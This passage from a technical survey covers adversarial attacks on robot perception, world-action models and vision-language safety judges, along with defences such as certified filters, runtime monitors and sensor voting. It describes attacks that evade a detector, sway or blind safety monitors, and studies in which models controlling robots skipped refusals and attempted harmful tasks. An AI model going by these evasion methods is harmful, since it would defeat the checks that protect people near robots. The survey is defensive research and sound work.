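Chen and colleagues tested this argument in simulation by making small digital changes to the camera image. Their attacker had white-box access to the world-action model but could not change its parameters or the software that used its predictions.

The attack barely affected LingBot-VA, an ordinary policy that takes its own prediction into account when it chooses an action. It completed 97.8% of its episodes without the attack and 96.6% when the attack corrupted its predictions. But the policy wasn't robust to every change in the image. At some strengths, random noise cut its success rate to zero, while an attack designed to disturb the prediction left it at 83% or more.

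The planner did much worse. Every five steps, it used another model, LaDi-WM, to predict the outcome of each of four candidate actions, then chose the one with the best score. On a single task, with 20 trials per condition, it succeeded 11 times without an attack, 14 times with random noise and once under attack.

It would be easy to conclude that the planner chose bad actions because it trusted bad predictions. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the altered image to only one part of the system at a time:

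| Image change | Part that received it | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11 |
| Random noise | Scoring and execution | 8 |
| Attack | Scoring and execution | 0 |
| Attack | Scoring only | 12 |
| Attack | Execution only | 0 |

The robot did as well as normal when only the planner's scoring used the altered image, but it failed every time when the step that carried out the chosen action used it. The scoring therefore did not cause the failures. The execution step uses the image directly and also uses a prediction to refine the action. Both routes share one image encoder, so Chen and colleagues could not separate their effects.

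They ran this control test only with larger image changes than the ones behind the 0.05 result. The comparison with the ordinary policy also involves two different models. LaDi-WM failed even when its planner scored the actions from clean images, so it may be easier to attack than LingBot-VA. The experiment shows that this robot was fragile, but it is weak evidence that relying on predictions was the cause.

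### Steering a prediction towards a chosen scene

To make a monitor miss a hazard, an attacker has to make the predicted future look safe, not just spoil the prediction. Chen and colleagues tried to make LingBot-VA predict a different scene of their choosing, such as another kitchen, and failed in all eight attempts. In the model's internal representation, the prediction moved about a fifth of the way to the target. The decoded frames still showed the original scene, and the attack did not fool a verifier.

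The attack worked better when the target was close to the normal prediction. When the target had the same camera view but a different instruction, the normal prediction was already 89% similar to it. The attack then fooled a verifier in all five tests, while random noise did so in one of five.

The main safety concern is a small change to the predicted future. A future in which a hand is missing from the table is nearly identical to the true one, so the failure to produce a different kitchen is weak evidence about whether an attacker could remove the hand. Chen and colleagues did not try to remove a person or an obstacle.

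A different attack suggests that small, targeted changes are feasible. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) examines a planner that is given a picture of the desired result and searches for actions whose predicted outcome matches it. The attack alters that picture almost invisibly so that the model encodes an object in the wrong position. Across four simulated tasks, it closed 82% to 95% of the squared distance to the false target, or roughly 58% to 78% of the plain distance. Chen and colleagues' attack covered a fifth of the plain distance.

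The damage depended on how much the task relied on the falsified position. The success rate fell from 86.0% to 30.0% in a two-room task where the planner directly controlled the falsified position, and from 61.2% to 26.0% for a reaching arm. In a task with a cube, it fell only from 81.4% to 62.3%, although the attack falsified the cube's position equally well. These figures measure task completion, and the planner had no safety monitor.

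### A detector for corrupted predictions

Chen and colleagues also propose a detector for corrupted predictions. LingBot-VA generates a prediction by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The detector passes the finished prediction back through the model and measures how much the model would still change it. The model should change a corrupted prediction more than a natural one, which needs little change, so the detector doesn't need a clean image for comparison.

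The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked prediction higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. This detector reached 0.89 against the weakest of three attack strengths and 1.00 against the other two. At a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of normal predictions, it caught 62% of the weakest attacks and all of the stronger ones.

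An attacker who knows about the detector can corrupt the predictions less to get a lower detection score. Chen and colleagues tested this on four tasks. They measured corruption as one minus the similarity between the attacked and normal predictions, so zero corruption means no change.

| Attacker's effort to avoid detection | Corruption | Share of original corruption | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
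| None | 0.279 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.241 | 86% | 0.88 |
| Medium | 0.156 | 56% | 0.31 |
| High | 0.064 | 23% | 0.06 |

Their figures do not support their conclusion that the defence holds because an attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the corruption. At the medium setting, the detector did worse than guessing, yet more than half of the corruption remained. The remaining corruption was 0.156, well above the 0.1 limit past which one of their verifiers treated a prediction as untrustworthy.

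An AUC far below 0.5 means the detector usually scored attacked predictions as more normal than genuine ones. An alarm that also reacted to suspiciously low scores might catch some of them, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test whether the remaining corruption was enough to change a planner's or a gate's decision.

An attacker can exploit even an alarm that works. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of score to build a safety gate that aborted a run when the prediction looked unnatural. Under attack, effective task success fell by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the gate's sensitivity. Corrupted predictions hardly affected the ordinary policy's performance, so most of these stops were probably needless. A pilot with three samples had suggested a catastrophic loss and an AUC of 1.00 for the gate. In the full test, with 179 samples, the loss was milder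 and the AUC was 0.771, which also casts some doubt on the perfect scores from the small detector tests.

### When the action departs from a plausible prediction

*BadWAM* deals with the other failure, in which the prediction stays plausible but no longer matches the action. The attacker intercepts the camera image, sends altered versions to the model and observes the outputs, without knowing the model's internals. The attack is digital, and Li, Yang and Wang do not claim that a printed pattern could reproduce it.

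They tested two versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. One version only disrupts the action. The other also tries to keep the predicted future close to what the model would have predicted from the unaltered image. Each figure for an attack covers 40 tasks with 20 trials each:

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Disrupts the action | Also preserves the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
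| Outputs only an action | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | Not applicable |
| Predicts future and action together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts the future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The largest reported drop, from 96.5% to 43.1%, comes from the model that outputs no predicted future. A monitor that judges predictions would have had nothing to inspect, so this result is not evidence that such a monitor can be fooled. The relevant figures are 63.0% and 67.0%. Random noise of the same size accounts for most of those losses, and the designed attack adds about eight percentage points in each case. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the prediction-preserving attack reduced success from 93.3% to 87.0% for one model and from 92.9% to 76.5% for the other.

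The attack also preserved less of the prediction than its name suggests. Compared with an attack of similar strength that made no attempt to preserve the predicted future, it reduced the average change in that future by only 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04 on the researchers' scale. The reduction appeared in 39 of the 40 tasks.

Li and colleagues did not run a monitor on any of these predictions. They measured how far each one was from the prediction the model would have made without an attack, but a monitor on a working robot wouldn't have that prediction for comparison. The altered predictions might have passed a monitor or triggered an alarm, so the claim that this attack gets past a safety check is still untested.

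Li and colleagues' data do give reason to doubt monitors that look only at predictions. Episodes that failed under attack tended to have larger changes in the action than episodes that succeeded, but the changes in the prediction overlapped between the two groups. In one example, the robot began with a sensible approach, then gradually drifted, knocked objects over and failed to grasp the second item. The researchers counted failed tasks, not collisions, so the success rates do not measure how often the robot moved dangerously.

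The attack is also slow. Finding the image changes took from under 3 to about 31 seconds for each new plan, depending on how thorough the search was, and that delay is workable only in simulation. But changes designed for one model worked almost as well on another, within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model on the robot.

Newer attacks are stronger. In *SteerTrace* (2026), a single image change per model, reused for every task, cut the success rates of six world-action models on RoboTwin from 87.0–93.5% to 0–2%. A second version of the attack tries to preserve the prediction. Unlike *BadWAM*, *SteerTrace* compares this version's effect on the predicted images with that of random noise. On LIBERO, the attack disturbed the predicted images less than noise did in two of three models, but on RoboTwin it disturbed them 1.5 to 6 times as much in all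 five models measured. Whether the prediction stays convincing therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

Most of this work is confined to simulation, but *PASA-KV* (2026), which also attacks world-action models, includes controlled trials on a physical tabletop arm. It also proposes a guard, but evaluates it only against a non-adaptive attacker, one who does not adjust to the defence. Chen and colleagues' detector did well against that kind of attacker, then failed against one who adjusted.

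### Comparing the prediction with the action and the outcome

Li and colleagues argue that safety depends on whether the action matches the prediction, not on the prediction alone. A monitor could check this if it also received the action as input. For a robot arm, software can calculate the gripper's path from the commanded movements and the joint sensors, then compare it with the path in the predicted frames. This would catch a gripper about to leave its predicted route, but not a hand missing from the frames, because the gripper's path would still match.

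A monitor can also wait for the next camera image and measure how far it differs from the prediction. *Spoofing the Latent State* tests such a surprise check, which reliably flagged a single false frame but missed about half of the attacks that altered the camera images consistently over time. Residual alarms in state estimation miss consistent false measurements for a similar reason. The surprise check never detected an altered goal picture, because the comparison doesn't include that picture. It also raises an alarm only after the robot has begun to move, which may be too late when a person is nearby.

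### Vision-language models as safety judges

Some hazards cannot be detected by measuring distances or checking for collisions. For example, a robot may move smoothly while pouring bleach into a cup. Recognising the danger requires knowing that bleach is poisonous and that people drink from cups, so developers use vision-language models to judge scenes and commands.

A separate judge matters most for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, because they output only actions and cannot refuse. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards that screen commands for two such policies. It paired five ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful motives, such as serving cream cheese to make a dog ill. The guards mostly caught bluntly worded harm. When they missed a request, the robot carried it out, and in the worst case 95% of harmful runs ended with the task complete and no warning. The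 tests did not falsify the guards' input, so they show how often a judge can miss a hazard even without an attack.

General-purpose models can also control a robot themselves, and their refusals then act as a safeguard within the policy rather than a separate safety layer. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, compared how often models refuse hazardous tasks in text and when controlling a robot. They gave seven models five such tasks, including placing a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for instructions in text. When six of them directed the grippers of a physical two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials.

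The most common cause was misperception. One model, GPT-6 Sol, described a baby doll as a bag and never recognised it as a doll. But in simulation, models failed to refuse even when the researchers gave them a list of the objects on the table. With that list, they refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples when asked in text for a plan, but never when they controlled the robot.

Only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been legible in the first image. Sun and colleagues infer that the models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A separate judge could examine every new image. It might also retain more of the caution that models show in text, because it only answers a question about the scene, but it would still depend on what the camera shows.

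Models can misperceive a scene even when no one has tampered with the images. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved safely when given a written description of the scenario, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model named in the results, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these results do not estimate everyday failure rates.

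### Blurred and altered images in RoboSpoof

RoboSpoof, a set of tests by the robot-evaluation developer Robocurve, measured the effect of degraded camera images. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes 900 trials in which five current models controlled a physical two-armed robot through three cameras. The correct response to every task was to refuse. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and making someone a drink from a bleach bottle.

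In some trials, the researchers blurred every camera frame. In others, they left the real hazards in place but edited the images so that the doll looked like an apple and the chemical bottles carried the names of ordinary drinks.

| Camera images | Harmful attempts in 300 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 | 97% |

The result for altered images is less surprising, because a model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to cut it, and in a real kitchen refusing would be a needless stop. The blurred images are more revealing because they contain no false object, only less detail, and a cautious system could have stopped for that reason alone. Four of the models attempted the task in 97% to 100% of blurred trials. The fifth, Gemini 4 Argon, attempted it in 45% of blurred trials but 85% of trials with altered images.

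Sun and colleagues found that doubt about an object can also make a model more careful. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. The two findings are consistent if models become cautious when they see signs of a hazard and are unsure, but not when the blur removes those signs.

In RoboSpoof, the bottles were empty and the electrical socket was not live. A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted the task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. The percentages therefore measure dangerous decisions, not injuries. The models that refused or complied were also driving the robot, and Antipov describes no separate monitor. A monitor with its own camera might have seen the doll clearly, but one that received the same blurred frames could have failed along with the policy.

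### Attacks on a separate judge

Attacks on vision-language models can be far less visible than blurring. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that subtle image changes designed on publicly available models also misled commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which gave confident answers about the wrong content. An attacker may therefore not need access to the judge model, although the tests involved uses such as fact-checking and product comparison, not robots.

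For a robot, the most dangerous change is one that hides a single hazard. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of safety refusals in robot planners, describes an earlier attack that does almost exactly this. The attack adds image noise that makes a planner miss one object, or detect one that is not there, without disturbing the rest of the scene. If the missing object were a hand, the judge would receive a scene that otherwise looked normal.

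These experiments show that the models a vision-language judge would use can misread an image. None of the experiments attacked a separate judge that could stop a robot, and how often such a misreading would lead a robot to move dangerously is unknown.

The RoboSpoof researchers recommend that robots stop when they lack the information to judge a scene, even if the user tells them to continue. This rule would address the blurred images, because software can measure blur without recognising any object, but not the altered ones, which looked sharp and complete. It would also let anyone who can dirty a lens halt the robot. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies a related attack, in which false safety alerts make the robot stop needlessly.

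## Bounding and detecting errors in a single input

A safety layer with only one source for a fact, such as one camera for a person's distance, cannot check that source against another. Designers can still make the layer allow for a certain amount of error, or add a detector that looks for signs of a wrong reading.

### Error margins

The simplest protection is to assume that the estimate contains the largest possible error. In the earlier example, the robot may approach at 1 m/s for each metre beyond a 0.5 m limit, so an estimate 0.4 m too long raised the permitted speed from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s. If the error can never exceed 0.4 m, the filter can subtract that amount from its safety margin, which brings the permitted speed back to 0.3 m/s.

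The filter doesn't know which estimates are wrong, so it also subtracts 0.4 m from accurate ones:

| True distance | Estimated distance | Safe speed | Permitted, no error margin | Permitted, 0.4 m error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | None, robot must back away |
| 0.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

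With accurate estimates, the robot approaches 0.4 m/s more slowly and never comes closer than 0.9 m to the person, so it would be too far away to hand someone a cup. In the last row, the error is 0.6 m, more than the filter allows for. The robot approaches too fast and, if the error persists, stops 0.3 m from the person.

Speed estimates need a margin too, because a robot moving faster than estimated needs more room to stop. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) subtracts an error term at every point along a predicted backup manoeuvre, so the manoeuvre stays safe even if the robot starts it from a slightly different state.

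Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add an extra term $\rho$ to the usual condition of a control barrier function (CBF):

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(\hat x) + \rho(\hat x)$$

The term is larger where the robot's actions have a stronger effect on the safety margin. Designers can build this filter without knowing how large the errors will be, but they need to know this to work out what the filter guarantees. The original guarantee still holds if the errors are small, but with larger errors the filter only keeps the robot within an enlarged set that includes some unsafe states, like the 0.3 m stopping distance in the table.

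### Actions that are safe for every possible state

A filter can also treat the estimate as a range and permit only actions that are safe for every state in it. The range contains infinitely many states, so the filter can't check them one by one. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) recasts the problem in a form a computer can solve.

This approach works poorly around obstacles. If the robot might be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, the two possibilities require steering in opposite directions. No single action suits both, so the robot slows down or gets stuck.

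Rober and colleagues compared several filters in the simulated drone flights described earlier. These are the results at the higher error level, with 1,000 flights per filter:

| Filter | Safety violations | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust CBF, weaker setting | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust CBF, stronger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
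| Safe for every state in the range | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Partial worst case | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned error margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The last two filters are the paper's own. The partial worst-case filter uses the worst case for how the safety margin would change if the robot took no action, but uses only the estimate to decide which way to steer. This avoids the indecision, and a quick calculation after each step can often confirm that the chosen action is safe across the whole range. The other filter uses a neural network to predict how much extra caution each situation needs, but it has no formal guarantee.

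On the Unitree Go2 walking robot, the learned filter avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, while the standard filter did so in seven. Rober and colleagues had set the learned filter's error bound to cover the drift and the sideways error that they added. Designers facing an attacker would have to choose the bound without knowing the size of the error.

### GUARDIAN

A neural network that estimates position from images has no obvious maximum error, because a barely visible change to the image can move its output a long way. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate a bound for each image while the system runs. Their filter works in five steps:

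1. The filter receives an image that an attacker may have altered. It assumes that no pixel differs from its true value by more than a set amount $\epsilon$.
2. Verification software calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output for every image within that assumption.
3. The filter widens the range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure in advance. If both assumptions hold, the resulting set $\bar{\mathcal X}$ contains the true state.
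4. The filter works out where the policy's command could lead from every state in the set, including the effect of disturbances such as wind.
5. If all the outcomes are safe, the command passes. Otherwise, the filter applies the action with the best worst-case outcome.

To judge whether an outcome is safe, the filter uses a function $V$ that engineers calculate beforehand with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. $V$ is zero or positive wherever the system can still avoid danger, whatever the disturbances do. A command $u$ passes if

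$$\min_{s\in\bar{\mathcal X},\;d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big) \ge 0$$

where $f$ gives the next state, starting from state $s$ with disturbance $d$.

Suppose a network estimates that a person is 1.2 m away, and the software finds that a permitted image change could have moved that estimate to anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 m. With a further 0.1 m of ordinary error, the person could be as close as 0.8 m, so the rule in the distance example would allow 0.3 m/s. If the range for the next image is only 1.1 to 1.3 m, the nearest possible distance is 1.0 m and the limit rises to 0.5 m/s, whereas a fixed error margin would stay the same for both images.

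In the main experiment, a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A white-box attacker could change each pixel of its camera image by up to 0.021, about 2% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the published example, the aircraft left the runway without a filter and stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the calculated ranges, all of which stayed on the runway. The calculations took about 0.03 seconds of the 0.1 seconds available per step, but the images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

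In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack caused larger errors when the landmarks formed a triangle than when they formed a square, and GUARDIAN's calculated range widened in the same places. GUARDIAN kept all the sample runs safe in both layouts, while a standard reachability filter did not. A third, one-dimensional test compared GUARDIAN with three robust CBF filters. Two were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let the system leave the safe set.

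The guarantee holds only if the same control direction improves safety from every possible state near the boundary. For an aircraft near the left edge of a runway, turning right helps whatever its exact position. A robot facing an obstacle may have no such direction, and in the later obstacle tests GUARDIAN allowed collisions and often failed to reach the goal in time. Calculating $V$ also becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows, which ruled GUARDIAN out of the drone comparison.

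Large patches fall outside the image changes that GUARDIAN assumed in the taxiing test, and none of its experiments included a patch. A printed patch can turn a white pixel black, a far larger change than 0.021. Raising $\epsilon$ enough to cover it would permit any image, and the calculated range would become too wide to be useful.

### Certified defences against patches

For patches, a better assumption is that the attacker can change pixels completely, but only within a small area. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to protect vision-language-action (VLA) policies. It covers parts of the camera image with square masks, spaced closely enough that at least one mask hides the whole patch. For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

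The patch's location is unknown, so CertVLA applies masks in pairs. It applies one mask, records the policy's action, then adds each mask in the set in turn, one of which must hide the patch. If none of the added masks changes the action much, the action must be close to what the policy would do with the patch hidden, and CertVLA certifies it. If no starting mask passes this test, the robot carries out the action that came closest to passing, without a certificate.

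Lu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm with a pick-and-place task, using ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with a patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate for every action. Ten trials are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the improvement from four to six. In simulated patch attacks on four policies with the defence, average success ranged from 83.5% to 94.0%, and fully certified success ranged from 61.8% to 94.0%.

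The certificate holds for any pattern, including one designed with knowledge of the defence, as long as the patch stays within the size limit. But it has several weaknesses as a safety guarantee:

- It promises only that the action is close to what the policy would do with the patch hidden. If the policy would hit someone anyway, the certificate doesn't prevent it.
- What counts as close is a design choice. In the main tests, the tolerance was strict enough that up to half of ordinary episodes could fail the check.
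- With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, certifying a single action takes at least 65 runs of the policy and can take more than 4,000.

CertVLA protects a policy, but a person detector would be harder to protect in the same way. Adversarial clothing can cover most of the body, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the person.

Uncertified defences are less demanding but offer no guarantee against new patches. *RECLAIM* searches the image for areas that attract unusual attention from the policy, discounts those explained by the robot's own arm, and tries local edits. It needs no retraining, unlike protective fine-tuning. In simulation, it raised task success under one attack from zero to 52.9%. But it took an average of 549 milliseconds per control step, during which an arm moving at 0.56 m/s would travel about 31 cm.

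### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* looks for inputs that differ from a model's training data, without assuming a maximum error. Some detectors check simple properties such as brightness. Others compare the network's internal activations with those recorded during training, or use a second network trained to reconstruct normal images, which reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. Each method produces a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

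*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to illustrate three sources of error. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers planned for. It might also meet a rare European sign that appeared in too few training images. Or the model might have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered well. In that last case the input looks ordinary and only the output is wrong, so a detector that checks only the image would find nothing unusual.

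A network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case an alarm causes a needless stop. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured both problems by simulating a perfect detector, which always identified correctly which images came from outside the normal test set. They used two image classifiers and 27 sets of unusual images. Even when the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the images were degraded or deliberately attacked.

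The simulated detector rejected every attacked image by definition, so the errors it missed were all on normal images. Suppose a classifier makes 60 errors on 1,000 normal images and 540 on 1,000 attacked ones. Rejecting all the attacked images removes 540 of the 600 errors but also 460 correct answers. The experiment shows that detecting every attack would still leave ordinary errors, but it doesn't measure how often a real detector would detect an attack.

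Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested working monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned range. Another checked four image properties, including brightness and the number of edges, and a third examined the network's internal activations. Each percentage is a share of all 2,212 test images:

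| Monitors in use | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal activations | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but the network had correctly handled roughly three out of four images they rejected. A robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done. The position check also relies on other sensors, so a safety layer that has only a camera can't use it.

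The image-property monitor performed unevenly on degraded images. With moderate out-of-focus blur, it rejected every image, including the 57.9% that the network still handled correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, it missed about five out of six errors.

None of these degraded images came from an attacker trying to avoid detection. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as errors on ordinary-looking inputs because the changes can be almost invisible. They leave these attacks to monitors that examine the network itself. Guérin and colleagues attacked the classifiers but did not try to fool a monitor. An attacker who does try can be much harder to catch, as Chen and colleagues found when they adapted their attack to their own detector of corrupted predictions.

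### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can respond safely. A drone whose camera fails over a busy road shouldn't land there, and by the time the alarm sounds it may no longer be able to reach a safe place. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by having the robot keep an escape plan ready before anything goes wrong.

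The designer first identifies a *recovery set*, the states in which the robot can stay safe without the failed sensor. For the drone, these could be states in which it has landed in a field. During normal operation, the software makes two plans at every step. The first carries out the task, and the second reaches the recovery set using only measurements that don't depend on the camera, such as speed. Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm sounds after that action, the robot can continue with the second plan without relying on the new, possibly false estimate.

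Planning an escape before a failure changes how the robot behaves even when no alarm sounds. In a simulated flight across a road, the drone slowed down and waited to cross until it had a plan for reaching the far side without its camera. A drone that looked for an escape only after the failure came down on the road. The alarm in these flights was perfect by design, so the flights tested the planning and not the detection.

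Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold using recorded runs in which they knew the true state. For each run with a fault, they noted the detector's score at the moment the estimate's error first exceeded the limit that the planner allows for. The resulting alarm has a bounded chance of missing a fault:

$$P(\text{missed fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + D$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk setting, $N$ is the number of recorded faults, and $D$ measures how much the faults that occur in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With 49 recorded faults, the second term adds two percentage points.

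The complete system was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose camera network had been trained only on images from clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could make the network's position estimates unreliable, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, and with the total allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in 900 test runs. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have left the runway if it had continued.

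The bound is much weaker against an attacker. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on bad weather, but an attack could cause a large error while keeping the detector's score low. Such faults would be very different from the recorded ones, so $D$ could be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

If a robot starts braking only when an alarm sounds, designers also have to include the alarm's delay in the robot's reaction time. In Parma and colleagues' cell, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay would reduce the permitted speed at two metres from 1.41 to 1.00 m/s.

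For an arm like the one in that cell, the natural fallback is to stop and hold still, which requires joint sensors but no camera. The method assumes that these remaining measurements are always accurate, so an attacker who also falsified them would defeat the fallback. Sinha and colleagues' system also has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the task.

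## Independent and redundant sensing

Sinha and colleagues' escape plan works only if the robot can still trust its remaining sensors. A second source of the same information can expose an error in the first, but only if the attack did not mislead both.

Definitions of common-cause failure differ in how much has to fail. The entry for *common cause failures* in Electropedia (2015), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, requires only that a single cause makes several items fail that would otherwise be considered independent. The functional safety standard IEC 61508, as Rausand and Lundteigen quote it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, also requires that these failures make the whole system fail. Under the IEC 61508 definition, a pattern that fools two cameras doesn't cause a common-cause failure if a radar still stops the robot.

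Safety standards allow for failures with a shared cause. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conservative assumption that 10% of dangerous failures have a common cause. Suppose each of two sensors fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were fully independent, both sensors would fail together once in a million uses. If a tenth of the failures affect both sensors, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. The 10% figure describes accidental faults, but an attacker can look for a weakness the sensors share and exploit it every time.

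### What two sensors can share

How much a second source helps depends on what it has in common with the first:

| Arrangement | Error it can expose | Single cause that could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical cameras | Dirt or damage on one lens | A pattern that both can see |
| Camera and LiDAR | A printed pattern, or a laser aimed at the LiDAR | An object whose shape misleads both |
| Camera and radar | A printed pattern, or darkness | An object designed to mislead both |
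| Policy and safety layer with one camera but separate networks | An error in one network | A blurred or falsified image |
| Policy and safety layer with one camera and one network | An unsafe command in a correctly perceived scene | Any error in the camera or network |

Duplicate cameras mainly protect against broken equipment. Mounting them at different angles helps somewhat, because many adversarial patterns are less effective from the side. However, researchers have already made adversarial clothing that works from several directions.

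A camera and a LiDAR measure different things. Ink on a shirt changes the camera image but hardly changes how long a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker has to find something that affects both measurements. The attacker avoids that difficulty if the safety layer uses the same camera as the policy. A second network may interpret the image differently, but it can't detect a hand that the image doesn't show.

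### Voting among three readings

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a person who stands one metre away. As in the earlier examples, the robot may approach at 1 m/s for each metre beyond 0.5 m, so the correct limit is 0.5 m/s. The safety layer could use the average of the readings, the median (the middle value) or the smallest:

| Readings | Limit from average | Limit from median | Limit from smallest |
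|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0, 1.0, **4.0** m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0, 1.0, **0.4** m | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | Stop |
| 1.0, **4.0**, **4.0** m | 2.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0, **0.4**, **0.4** m | 0.1 m/s | Stop | Stop |

The false readings are in bold. The average is the worst choice against an attacker, because one false reading can move it as far as the attacker likes. With one false reading, the median stays within the range of the two accurate ones, so it doesn't cause a missed hazard or a needless stop. With two false readings that agree, the median gives the most dangerous limit in the table.

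Using the smallest reading prevents missed hazards as long as one sensor is accurate. But it also lets any one sensor stop the robot, and ordinary noise slows the robot slightly because the layer always picks the most pessimistic value. The choice depends on whether a missed hazard or an unnecessary stop is worse. Near people, a designer might accept the extra stops.

A sensor that detects nobody gives no distance. If the software treats that as a clear path, the effect is the same as a reading that is too long. The median is still reliable if one sensor misses the person, but it fails if a single garment hides the person from two cameras, even though the third sensor is working.

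### The Secure Safety Filter

Voting needs several sensors that measure the same quantity. A robot can also check different quantities against each other over time. If its speed sensor reads 1 m/s for a second, its position should change by about a metre. The *Secure Safety Filter* uses this principle without trusting any sensor in advance. The designer chooses the largest number $s$ of the robot's $p$ sensors that an attacker might control, and the largest error $d_{\max}$ that ordinary noise can cause. The filter then repeats these steps:

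1. It collects a short history of sensor readings and motor commands, with at least as many readings per sensor as the robot has state variables.
2. It forms every possible group of $p-s$ sensors. At least one group contains only honest sensors, but the filter doesn't know which.
3. For each group, it searches for a starting state that explains all the readings to within the noise limit. If none exists, it discards the group.
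4. It uses the recorded commands to calculate where each remaining starting state would have led by now, and widens each result to allow for noise.
5. It chooses the action closest to the policy's command that is safe for every remaining state.

The test in step 3 is

$$\|\mathcal O_i x - Y_i\|_\infty \le d_{\max} \quad \text{for every sensor } i \text{ in the group}$$

Here $x$ is the starting state, $\mathcal O_i x$ lists the readings that sensor $i$ should have given from that state, and $Y_i$ lists the readings it did give, both with the effect of the commands removed. The double bars give the largest difference between corresponding readings. In the last step, the filter applies the same step-by-step CBF condition as KNOWS, but to every possible state instead of every obstacle.

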